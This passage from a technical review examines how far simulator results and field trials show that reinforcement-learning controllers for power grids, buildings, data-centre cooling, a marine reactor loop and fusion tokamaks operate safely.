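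The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the controller before the test. Suppose someone tests 20 controllers, each with a true violation rate of one day in 10,000, and reports the one with the best record. Each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 days without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The selected controller therefore needs another test on new days.

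Counting half-hour steps instead of days doesn't help, because the steps aren't independent trials. The half-hours of one day share the same weather, and a generator that starts at noon is usually still running at one o'clock. If the steps were independent, the 1.44 million half-hours in the 30,000 days would give a bound of two violations per million.

### Repeated days and easy days

Days taken from historical records may not be independent either. The main test on the transmission grid used data from January to March 2026, only 90 days. That simulator has no randomness once the demand and weather data are fixed, so a policy that doesn't randomise gets the same result each time it replays a day. Running 30,000 days would replay each one about 333 times and add no new information. Even if all 90 days were clean and independent, the bound would be 3.3 per cent, and it would apply only to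 winter and early spring.

Neighbouring days also resemble each other, because a cold spell can last a week or more. If days came in blocks of ten that were nearly identical, 30,000 clean days would provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound would be one in 1,000.

Grid2Op can use a program that produces artificial series of demand and generation, which could supply 30,000 different days. The bound would then apply to the kind of days the program produces. If it never produces a windless week in January, such a week remains untested, however long the clean record is.

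A clean record also means little if the test is too easy. In Pan and colleagues' task with twelve batteries, inverters and flexible loads, the network had no voltage violations under normal conditions even with every device idle. Voltages never rose above the level at the supply point, including in a test with twice the solar capacity, so no controller had to deal with high voltage. In the data-centre task, no controller overheated the servers or ran short of power, including one that did no scheduling. Running a do-nothing controller through the same test is a simple way to check whether a clean record reflects any skill.

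### Where the simulator can be wrong

A simulator can misrepresent the dynamics, the rules that determine the next state from the current one. Linearised power flow, for instance, ignores reactive power, which also uses some of a line's capacity. A line that carries 95 megawatts of ordinary power and 40 megavolt-amperes of reactive power has a total load of √(95² + 40²) ≈ 103 megavolt-amperes. If the limit is 100 megavolt-amperes, the line is overloaded, but the linear calculation shows it at 95 per cent of its limit.

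The simulator can also misrepresent disturbances, which are events the controller can't influence, such as weather, demand and faults, and errors in its measurements and forecasts. Pan and colleagues' transmission controller always receives a correct forecast of total demand for the next two hours. A controller that has learned to rely on such forecasts might switch on too few generators when a real forecast is too low.

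The simulator may get the available actions wrong by including one that the equipment can't carry out or leaving out one that operators use every day.

Finally, the safety cost may not measure the relevant danger. Linearised power flow fixes every voltage, so a simulator that uses it cannot register a voltage violation, whatever the controller does. A result with no violations in Pan and colleagues' transmission task is therefore evidence about overloads and reserve, but not about voltage.

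A safety cost can also count the right events but combine them badly. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes hard limits on every step as crucial for power systems, but RL2Grid adds up its safety cost for overloads over the month. The total rises by 24 whether one line is slightly overloaded in 24 separate steps or 24 lines are heavily overloaded at once, although in the second case the grid would probably be about to collapse.

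### What RL2Grid leaves out

Marchesini and colleagues list what RL2Grid would need before anyone could use it to develop controllers for deployment. The right-hand column below gives a likely consequence of each gap.

| Missing from RL2Grid | What is wrong | Possible effect on a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Grids with hundreds to thousands of nodes | Dynamics | A policy that copes with 118 nodes may fail on a network with more ways for a fault to spread |
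| Real operating data | Disturbances | Unusual combinations of demand and weather may be absent |
| A systematic check that the grid survives the loss of any single component | Disturbances and safety cost | A state counts as safe although one fault would cause a cascade |
| Realistic consequences of an overload | Dynamics and safety cost | Failures follow the simulator's rule instead of operators' practice |
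| Limits on which equipment can connect to which busbar | Available actions | The policy may depend on a connection that the substation can't make |
| Accurate models of storage and of phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines | Dynamics and available actions | The policy may expect more or less control than the operator has |

There is also debate about how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. A policy that reconfigures a substation every few minutes incurs no penalty in the simulator, but could damage the switches in a real substation.

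The lack of a check for single failures, which engineers call an N-1 security check, is probably the most serious of these gaps. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and have a limit of 100. Neither is overloaded, so the safety cost is zero. If one fails and its power moves to the other, the remaining line carries 120 megawatts. An operator following the N-1 rule would reject the original state, but training on the simulator's safety cost does not directly teach a controller to avoid it.

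In some RL2Grid tasks, an "opponent" causes faults at random. If each of the 186 lines in the largest grids were equally likely to fail, it would take about 1,080 faults on average for every line to fail at least once. Each fault would also occur in only one of the grid's many possible states. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing failures exhaustively or using an opponent designed to find the particular controller's weaknesses.

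### The two-state line with an inaccurate model

The invented power line from the theory section shows how such errors change the result. At a safety limit of 0.2, the best policy trims a hot line during half of all hours and earns a reward of 8. Suppose an operator computes this policy in a simulator and then uses it on a line that behaves differently.

| How the real line differs from the simulator | Real safety cost | Real reward |
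|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.2 | 8 |
| Trimming has a safety cost of 0.6, not 0.4 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Resting cools the line only three times in four | 0.213 | 7.87 |
| The equipment ignores the command to trim and keeps pushing | 0.5 | 8.5 |

In the second row, the safety cost is 50 per cent over the limit, but the reward is exactly what the simulator predicted. In the last row, the reward is higher than predicted. An operator who monitored only revenue would get no warning in either case.

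If trimming really has a safety cost of 0.6, a policy can trim in at most a third of all hours and stay within the limit of 0.2. That policy has a safety cost of 0.4/3, or about 0.133, in the uncorrected simulator, so an operator who knows the real cost can find it by setting the simulator's limit to 0.133 instead of 0.2. The controller then rests a hot line half the time instead of a third of the time, and the reward falls from 8 to 7.67, which is the best possible on the real line at a limit of 0.2.

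The right margin depends on the error. If the error is in resting, as in the third row, the operator has to set the simulator's limit to about 0.187. Tightening every limit by a fixed percentage would be too much for some errors and too little for others.

Leaving a useful action out of a simulator causes a different kind of error. Without trimming, the best policy at a limit of 0.2 rests a hot line two thirds of the time and pushes it otherwise, for a reward of 7.6. That policy would be safe on the real line, but would earn 0.4 less than the best safe policy. An operator using this simulator would also overestimate how much reward is lost compared with having no limit, which is 2.4 in the simulator and 2 on the real line. The operator would underestimate how much reward a small relaxation of the limit would add, because the shadow price at 0.2 is 3 without trimming and 5 with it.

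### Does failure tell more than success?

We can probably learn more from a failure in a simple simulator than from a success. A controller that can't manage an easy version of a problem probably can't manage the real one, but passing an easy test is little evidence that it can. In RL2Grid, for example, PPO with the idle rule did almost perfectly on the 14-node grid and badly on the larger ones.

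Suppose, for example, that half of all candidate controllers are fit for a real grid, and that 95 per cent of the fit ones and 60 per cent of the unfit ones pass the simulator test. A pass then raises the probability that a controller is fit from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. Failure is much more informative because fit controllers rarely fail.

Suppose the simulator also has an artificial rule that makes 40 per cent of controllers fail, whether or not they are fit. A pass still raises the probability to 61 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 40 per cent, so failure has lost most of its value as evidence. A very hard test can even reverse the asymmetry. If half of the fit controllers pass and only 5 per cent of the unfit ones do, a pass raises the probability to 91 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 34 per cent.

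Grid2Op automatically disconnects overloaded lines, which could cause failures of this kind. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't fully reflect practice, since operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. In the tasks limited to switching, the controller can't pay power stations to change their output, as an operator would. It also can't disconnect a few customers to save the rest of the grid, because that ends the episode just as a complete blackout would. Some of the blackouts on the larger grids may therefore have been impossible to avoid with the available actions.

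One way to check this is to look for any controller that succeeds under the same rules, however it works. PPO with the idle rule succeeded on the 14-node grid, but no such example exists for the larger grids. Another way is to change the suspicious rule, for example by allowing a longer overload before disconnection, and train the controller again. If the failures disappear, they reflect the rule more than the learning method.

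### Training on many simulators

Since no simulator is exact, a designer can use domain randomisation, which means training a controller on many versions of the simulator with different settings, such as line ratings or battery losses. In its usual form for constrained problems, the controller has to meet the safety limit on average over the versions. *SPiDR* (2025), which presents a method for moving a controller to physical equipment without further training, points out that meeting the limit on average doesn't guarantee safety on the real system.

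In the invented power line example, suppose the designer knows only that trimming has a safety cost of 0.4 or 0.6 and considers both equally likely. The limit is still 0.2.

| What the designer does | Share of hours spent trimming | Reward | Safety cost if trimming's is 0.4 | Safety cost if trimming's is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.4 | 1/2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Meets the limit on average | 2/5 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
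| Meets the limit in both cases | 1/3 | 7.67 | 0.133 | 0.2 |

Meeting the limit on average leaves an even chance of exceeding it, because the one real line has one of the two values. Meeting the limit in both cases lowers the reward by 0.33 compared with the first row. That loss is unnecessary if trimming's safety cost is 0.4, but the designer can't know this in advance.

*SPiDR* derives an upper bound on the real safety cost from a bound on how far the simulators might underestimate it. If training keeps this upper bound within the limit d, the real safety cost is also within d. The guarantee depends on the quality of the simulators. To justify trusting them, the paper cites earlier successes in transferring policies from such simulators to several kinds of robot.

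Even a small error in the simulator can require a large margin. Suppose that at every step the real system has a 0.1 per cent chance of entering a state where all later steps are unsafe, and the simulator omits this. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a safety cost of 1 for each unsafe step, the expected discounted cost rises from zero to about 9. If an error of this size is possible and the limit is 25, the designer has to train with a limit of about 16.

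### Limits that hold in the worst case

Robust Markov decision processes formalise this caution. The designer specifies an uncertainty set of plausible models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a set containing the transition probabilities consistent with a historical dataset. *Fuz-RL* (2026) defines a constrained version in which the set contains every model within a chosen distance of the simulator and the policy must also respect a safety limit.

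The 3/n bound gives a simple way to build an uncertainty set from records. Suppose the power line's log contains 100 hours of rest, and the line cooled every time. The chance that resting fails to cool it is then at most about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A policy that meets the limit of 0.2 throughout this range has a guaranteed reward of 7.98, close to the full 8. If the log contained only five hours of rest, the chance of failure could be as high as 45 per cent, and the guaranteed reward would fall to 7.56. More data about resting could therefore raise the guaranteed reward by up to 0.42 per hour, without any change to the line or the limit.

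Many methods treat the errors for each state and action as independent, an assumption called rectangularity. This makes the worst case easier to compute, but it also lets the worst value for every action occur at once. If hot weather makes resting less effective and cold weather makes trimming more dangerous, a rectangular set includes a line with both problems, although no real line would have both. The resulting policy is safe but gives up more reward than necessary.

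*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) states that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value, so the real system can't do worse than the calculated value. This holds only if the real system is in the uncertainty set, and someone has to choose how large that set should be. The usual theory also covers only some kinds of error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* concentrates on uncertain transition probabilities and treats the rewards as known. Widening the set of transitions can't reveal that the safety cost omits voltage or that the simulator lacks an action.

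### A reactor cooling loop with false temperature readings

If a submarine's reactor loses a coolant pump, the crew may have to shut it down. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, studied running it at reduced power instead and letting the water circulate by itself as hot water rises and cooled water sinks. This flow is hard to predict, partly because it changes when the submarine tilts. They trained a controller to cope with errors in its measurements.

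The simulator has two loops of pipe, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor. At each step, PPO chooses which heaters to turn on, using the angle of the submarine and the latest three temperatures in each loop. The reward is the number of heaters in use, minus a fixed penalty if the temperature reaches its limit. This penalty is the only training signal for safety. In tests that started from different temperatures and angles, the trained controller kept the water below the limit. When a heat exchanger lost some of its cooling capacity during a run, the controller turned off more heaters.

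To make the policy more robust, Montana and colleagues trained it with false temperature readings, up to 1 kelvin from the true value. At each step, they used the policy's own neural network to calculate the error that would make the policy most uncertain about what to do. When they then raised the errors to 4 kelvin, the policy still kept the water below the limit once the initial transient had passed. With larger errors it failed, though its reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained on accurate readings.

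A policy trained with random errors was more cautious than the one trained with targeted errors and used fewer heaters near the limit. Montana and colleagues think the targeted errors made the controller try more varied actions during training, so it learned more accurately where the danger begins. If so, robust training doesn't always reduce reward, and some of the random-error policy's caution came from poor exploration. But they compared these two policies only through maps of their chosen actions. The test with growing errors covered only the targeted-error policy and the one trained on accurate readings, so it doesn't show whether training with random or targeted errors protects better.

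They present the test as a check on robustness to modelling errors, but it changes only what the controller measures, and the water still responds to the heaters exactly as it did in training. The run with the weakened heat exchanger changes the dynamics, but it is a single demonstration. The targeted errors are also designed to disrupt the policy's decisions, not to overheat the water. A thermometer that always read 4 kelvin too low might be more dangerous, because the policy runs close to the limit.

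Montana and colleagues also approximated the policy with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that an engineer can read. The tree showed that the policy turns on all the heaters if one loop is much hotter than the other. The simulated water never reaches that state, so the policy was never penalised for this behaviour, and no test in the simulator could have revealed it. The researchers consider it arguably harmless because the physics of the loops prevents such a temperature difference. But a broken thermometer could still give a false reading that shows one, and the controller acts on those readings. The tree matched the policy in up to 97 per cent of cases, so proving the tree safe would leave at least 3 per cent of the policy's decisions unchecked.

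### What a stress test measures

The reactor study stress-tests the policy by increasing the temperature errors until it fails. This is more informative than testing at one chosen level, where a pass doesn't show how close the policy was to failing. If the thermometers on a real loop were accurate to within 1 kelvin, a policy that tolerates errors of 4 kelvin would have some margin for this kind of fault.

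A stress test doesn't show how often the harsh conditions occur. If line ratings on the simulated transmission grid fell to 85 per cent on one day in ten, PPO-Lagrangian's overall overload rate would rise from 5.9 to about 6.9 per cent. The frequency of such days has to come from weather records or equipment data.

Designers usually vary one condition at a time, as Pan and colleagues did, which makes the cause of a failure clear. But in a hot country, a heatwave raises demand and lowers line ratings at the same time, because air conditioners run harder and the lines lose less heat to the air. The combined effect could be larger than the sum of the separate effects, because a line can absorb extra load only until its margin is gone. Three levels each of rating, demand, wind and forecast error make 81 combinations, but at the speed of Pan and colleagues' simulator, 1,000 days of each would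 take a little over a minute, so computing time is no reason to leave combinations out. It is harder to find enough different days and to choose ranges wide enough to include the real grid. Pan and colleagues warn that good results in their simulator don't guarantee safe operation of a real power system.

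## Evidence from physical systems

Trials on real equipment expose a learned policy to actual weather, sensors and machinery rather than simplified models of them. Researchers have run such trials in buildings, data centres, power stations and fusion devices. The best-documented trials lasted from about a second to three months, and in most of them the policy acted on the machinery through other control systems.

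### Advice, set-points and direct control

Some policies only recommend actions, and a person decides whether to take them. A widely quoted 2016 report claimed that a neural network's recommendations cut the energy Google used for cooling by 40 per cent. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later researchers criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

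More often, the policy chooses set-points, or target values, such as a water temperature. The equipment's existing controllers then try to reach them, and fixed bounds usually limit the values the policy can choose. Under direct control, the policy itself commands a valve, switch or power supply, so a bad command reaches the equipment unless a separate protection stops it. A clean safety record is weaker evidence about the policy itself when the policy has less authority.

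### A month in an occupied house

In January and February 2025, a learned controller chose the thermostat set-points for a heat pump in a 1920s house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares this controller with the thermostat's normal operation and with model predictive control (MPC). The data for both came from the same house two winters earlier.

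Both advanced controllers planned 24 hours ahead with a simple thermal model and sent a new set-point every hour. The MPC controller's model stayed fixed. The learned controller began by imitating a month of the house's records, without a separate simulator, and then adjusted its model and its weights on comfort and energy every day. A fixed rule blocked set-points below 17 degrees, and the manufacturer's software still ran the compressor and fan. Occupants could report discomfort through a survey.

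| | Normal thermostat | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

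The 95 per cent confidence intervals, given in brackets, are too wide to show which of the two advanced controllers saved more. Halving their width would take about four times as many days of data from each controller.

Much of the learned controller's energy saving came from keeping the house colder, which a designer could also do by turning down the thermostat. The average indoor temperature was more than a degree below the occupants' average preference of 19.5 degrees, and predicted dissatisfaction was above the 10 per cent that practitioners usually accept. When the comparison accounts for indoor temperature, the controller's estimated saving is smaller than MPC's.

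The occupants complained three times during the month. The first complaint came on the second day, when the temperature dropped before the controller had adjusted its weights. When the other two came, the room and the set-point were both at 18 degrees, the recorded preference for that hour. A safety metric that counted departures from the preferred temperature would have recorded no violation either time.

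Daily learning also led the model to imply, strangely, that sunshine cooled the house, and reduced the weight on the heat pump's energy use to zero. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the data had too little variety, because the controller always took the action it thought best. The thermostat relied on its own sensor, which was in a different place from the one the policy used, and often switched the heating off early. The system therefore delivered less heating power than planned and used less energy than the policy predicted.

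Faults in outside services and measuring equipment interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in total. Such faults can also cause the controller to learn from false examples, as when a command never reaches the thermostat but is logged as carried out. Mulayim and colleagues recommend checking the thermostat's actual set-point before using the data. A simulator would reveal this problem only if its designer had included lost commands.

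Only four earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes were found, totalling 43 test days. The longest, a 30-day trial in a Swiss demonstration building published in 2025, used a controller trained in a neural-network simulator. It saved 26 to 32 per cent of energy compared with a measured baseline, without loss of comfort. A five-day trial in Tennessee reported cost savings of 11 to 21 per cent, but against a simulated baseline, so an error in the simulator could have looked like a saving. Even if all 43 days had passed without a violation, that would show only that the daily violation rate was probably below about 7 per cent, and the days were split among four different controllers.

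### Two commercial cooling plants

An earlier pair of trials had a stronger design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site the controller ran a chiller plant, which cools the water that circulates through the buildings. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

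Every five minutes, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 possible actions, each a combination of set-points and on-off commands. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded any action for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks exceeded a limit. For example, if the average predicted water temperature was 44.5°F and the standard deviation was 0.7°F, the sum of 45.2°F would exceed a limit of 45°F. The controller then usually picked the remaining action with the best energy score, but 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising action for which the networks' predictions differed.

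The team had no accurate simulator, so they trained the networks on records from the plants. The existing controller's records were a poor source because that controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its actions. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load without using the actions. Ordinary prediction error didn't reveal this. The team discovered it by changing one action at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the prediction changed sensibly. They eventually trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

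The old controller ran the equipment until an operator flipped a switch to give the policy control. Control returned to the old controller automatically if the policy exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable action. The research team and Trane could each switch the policy off as well. The building management system checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

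The old and learned controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Alternating days meant that both controllers ran in the same season and on much the same equipment, which was not possible in the Indiana house comparison. The team had also tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings weren't due to a poorly tuned baseline.

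The learned controller was designed so that it could not break any of the 59 limits on its actions. It met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team worked with Trane to correct those limits. Others ruled out actions that the old controller routinely took. Defining the safety limits was therefore part of the experiment, and violation counts from before and after a correction aren't comparable.

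Savings were largest in cool weather with light loads. On hot days with heavy loads, the equipment ran close to capacity, which left fewer choices. The trials took place as the seasons changed between warm and cool, so a midsummer trial would probably have shown smaller savings.

The policy also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the policy set that chiller to 47°F to get the permitted 45°F. This saved energy but could become a hazard if a technician recalibrated the thermometer, because the same setting would then produce water 2°F too warm until the policy learned otherwise.

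### After the cooling trials

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller wasn't a form of predictive control. The difference between the two methods is small for a policy that predicts the next 15 minutes and picks the best action. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres.

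Later reports on data centres are encouraging but give less detail. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report that a controller trained on past records achieved energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. Su and colleagues mention pilots at small Canadian data centres that cut annual electricity use by nearly 12 per cent. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

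Su and colleagues also describe a large commercial building in northern Europe where spending on heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 54 per cent. The team trained the controllers in a model calibrated with energy data. The project began with a survey of the building and interviews about its known problems, so part of the saving may have come from fixing what the survey found.

The power station examples are closer to the heavy industrial plants that motivate much of the simulation research. One system tunes four gas turbines in Dubai to reduce emissions. Another, DeepThermal, adjusts combustion in four Chinese coal-fired plants. Its developers trained it on one to two years of operating records and used Lagrangian relaxation, the approach behind PPO-Lagrangian, to handle the constraints. In experiments at three load levels, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per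 cent within about an hour.

These figures are relative to the plant's condition at the start of each experiment. There was no parallel run under the old controls, so a change in the coal or slow drift in the boiler could explain part of such a small gain. Su and colleagues report no violation counts for DeepThermal, and experiments of 60 to 90 minutes would in any case be too short to reveal rare violations.

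### From a simulator to a fusion device

The clearest example of direct control comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies entirely in a simulator and then ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further adjustment. Each policy read magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

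Several features of the training helped the policies transfer. The simulator included delays, measurement noise and voltage errors. Its designers varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile over ranges based on earlier experiments. They also penalised the policies for approaching conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly, and stopped the simulated run if a policy reached them. The policies thus learned to stay where the simulator was reliable. They learned to stay within operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way.

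On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control after about 0.09 seconds. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 2 centimetres.

| Plasma | Typical error in current | Typical error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall, unstable shape | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
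| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for the ITER reactor | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity" shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" shape | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The typical errors are root-mean-square values, and all are below the two thresholds. But with a typical shape error of 1.6 centimetres, the boundary was probably more than 2 centimetres off at times. The boundary reconstruction is accurate only to about 1 centimetre, so the smallest shape errors are within measurement uncertainty.

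The tall shape was a severe test of timing because a small vertical displacement of that plasma grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 0.7 milliseconds, and the policy can make only seven decisions in that time. A policy that worked only with instant, noise-free measurements would probably have failed. The results are therefore strong evidence that a policy can transfer from a good simulator to fast and unstable equipment. But they come from individual demonstrations of about a second each, so they don't establish how often a discharge would fail in routine use.

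In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) attribute the limited use of reinforcement learning in place of conventional control partly to persistent errors, long training times and the difficulty of designing a reward that leads to accurate control. Their changes included giving the policy the accumulated error as an input, similar to the integral term in a PID controller. In simulation, the changes improved the accuracy of the plasma shape by up to 65 per cent and made training for new tasks at least three times faster. They report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulation results.

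Other groups have since extended the work. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to an American tokamak, with a different simulator. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses another way a plasma can become unstable. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) covers the shutdown phase.

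### Simulated and measured results side by side

Measuring the simulation-to-reality gap directly requires testing the same policy against the same comparison controller under the same conditions, both in simulation and in the real system. Trials rarely provide all three, but a study by Silvestri and colleagues comes close. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), they trained an SAC controller for a building's heating and cooling in a simplified thermal model calibrated with measurements.

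In simulation, the controller regulated temperature as well as an ideal MPC but used 29 per cent more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it regulated temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Because these comparisons use different baselines, they don't show whether the 29 per cent disadvantage grew or shrank in the real building. Running the rule-based controller in the simulator with that season's weather would have provided a common baseline.

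Even a complete comparison needs separate figures for reward and safety. Suppose a simulator predicts that the old controller will use 100 units of energy and the learned one 85, but in the real building they use 120 and 102. Both predictions are too low by the same proportion, so the errors cancel and the predicted saving of 15 per cent is exactly right. Now suppose the simulated rooms peak at 25.8 degrees, under a limit of 26, and the real rooms are half a degree warmer. The real rooms exceed the limit, because the limit is a fixed number and the simulator's error does not cancel.

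The Indiana house shows a different gap, between a controller's model of the house and the house itself. The learned controller's model was off by 0.64 degrees in validation, compared with 0.41 for the MPC model. Some settings gave the learned controller's model a lower error, but the resulting models seemed to badly underestimate the effect of the heating, so Mulayim and colleagues rejected them. As with Luo and colleagues' networks, a low prediction error didn't guarantee that the model had learned the effect of an action.

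### Tests between simulation and full control

A policy can move from a simulator to full control in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes two intermediate stages before the policy controls anything in a working data centre.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real devices to a simulated system. For example, a computer calculates the voltages on a grid in real time and passes them as electrical signals to a physical inverter or controller. The computer then measures the device's response and uses it in the next step of the calculation. This can expose delays, lost messages and devices that don't carry out the policy's commands exactly.

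Hardware tests can reveal delays that a simulator leaves out. Su and colleagues put the response time for emergency control of a power system at 100 to 300 milliseconds. If a policy takes 60 milliseconds to measure, 80 to compute and 90 to send the command, the total of 230 would be fast enough for some emergencies and too slow for others. A simulator that applies every action instantly would not show this difference. A hardware test still relies on simulation for everything else, so if the simulated grid leaves out a way for faults to spread, connecting a real inverter won't add it.

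The other intermediate stage, often called shadow mode, is to run the policy on live data but only log its recommendations while the existing controller stays in charge. Operators can see how the policy handles real sensor faults and unusual days, and look for recommendations that no engineer would accept, without risk to the equipment. Luo and colleagues similarly compared their policy's choices with the old controller's, and so found some of the limits that were too strict.

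A log of a policy's recommendations doesn't show what would have happened if they had been followed. In the invented power line example from the theory section, suppose the current operator always runs the line normally, so it never gets hot. A learned policy in shadow mode would recommend pushing the line every hour. After 1,000 hours, the log would contain 1,000 identical recommendations and no information about how the policy handles a hot line, the only state in which it can incur a safety penalty.

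| Stage | What is real | Uncertainty it removes | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | Some devices and their communications | Delays and responses of those devices | Behaviour of the simulated part |
| Logged recommendations | Sensor data and operating conditions | Whether the policy copes with real inputs | What would happen if someone carried out its actions |
| Supervised control of a small part | Everything in that part | Effects of the policy's actions there, in the conditions that occur | Rare events, and effects at full scale |

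*LC-Opt* presents these stages as a path to deployment and doesn't report results from them.

### How protections and selective reporting affect the record

Existing protections make a trial acceptable, but they also hide the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous on one day in 20, and the building's own safety checks stop 19 out of 20 of these proposals. A violation then occurs on one day in 400. Over 45 days, about as long as the learned policy could have run at each of Luo and colleagues' sites, the controller has an 89 per cent chance of causing no violations. Counting interventions as well as violations would show how often the policy proposes something dangerous. This count also matters if the operator later removes or changes the protections.

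Automatically switching back to the old controller has a similar effect. It cuts short the policy's worst episodes, so the measured violations reflect both the policy and the switch. That figure is right for an operator who plans to keep the switch, but it doesn't show how the policy would behave without the switch.

The developers of the learned controllers helped evaluate them at the cooling plants, on TCV and in the Indiana house. Developers make many decisions that can affect a result, such as when to pause a trial and which days to exclude. Luo and colleagues and Mulayim and colleagues reduce this concern somewhat by describing their difficulties at length, including problems that reflect badly on their controllers. An outside evaluator who fixed the limits and the analysis in advance would reduce it further.

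Unpublished failures could distort the overall picture more than any single decision. The learned controller's estimated saving in the Indiana house has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If ten teams each tested a controller that saved nothing, with errors of that size, the best result would on average show a saving of about 14 per cent, similar to several of the published figures. Trials that alternate controllers over several months should have smaller errors, so their results are less likely to be due to luck, but nobody knows how many disappointing trials went unreported.

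### Transmission grids

Su and colleagues' list of public deployments includes no trial of learned closed-loop control on a transmission grid or a microgrid. For now, they consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for the core dispatch of a power grid, where occasional violations are unacceptable, and for protective relays, which must respond to every kind of fault within milliseconds. They recommend starting with microgrids, buildings and programmes that adjust customers' demand before moving to regional grids.

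A fallback that works in a building may also be too slow for a grid. If a cooling policy makes a mistake, the old controller can take over while the rooms warm slowly. On a grid, a cascading failure may already have begun by then, and handing control back doesn't restore the earlier state. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists scaling to large power systems and integration with existing infrastructure among the remaining challenges. The successful trials in buildings and on TCV provide little evidence about either, because each involved a single installation whose failure would have stayed local.
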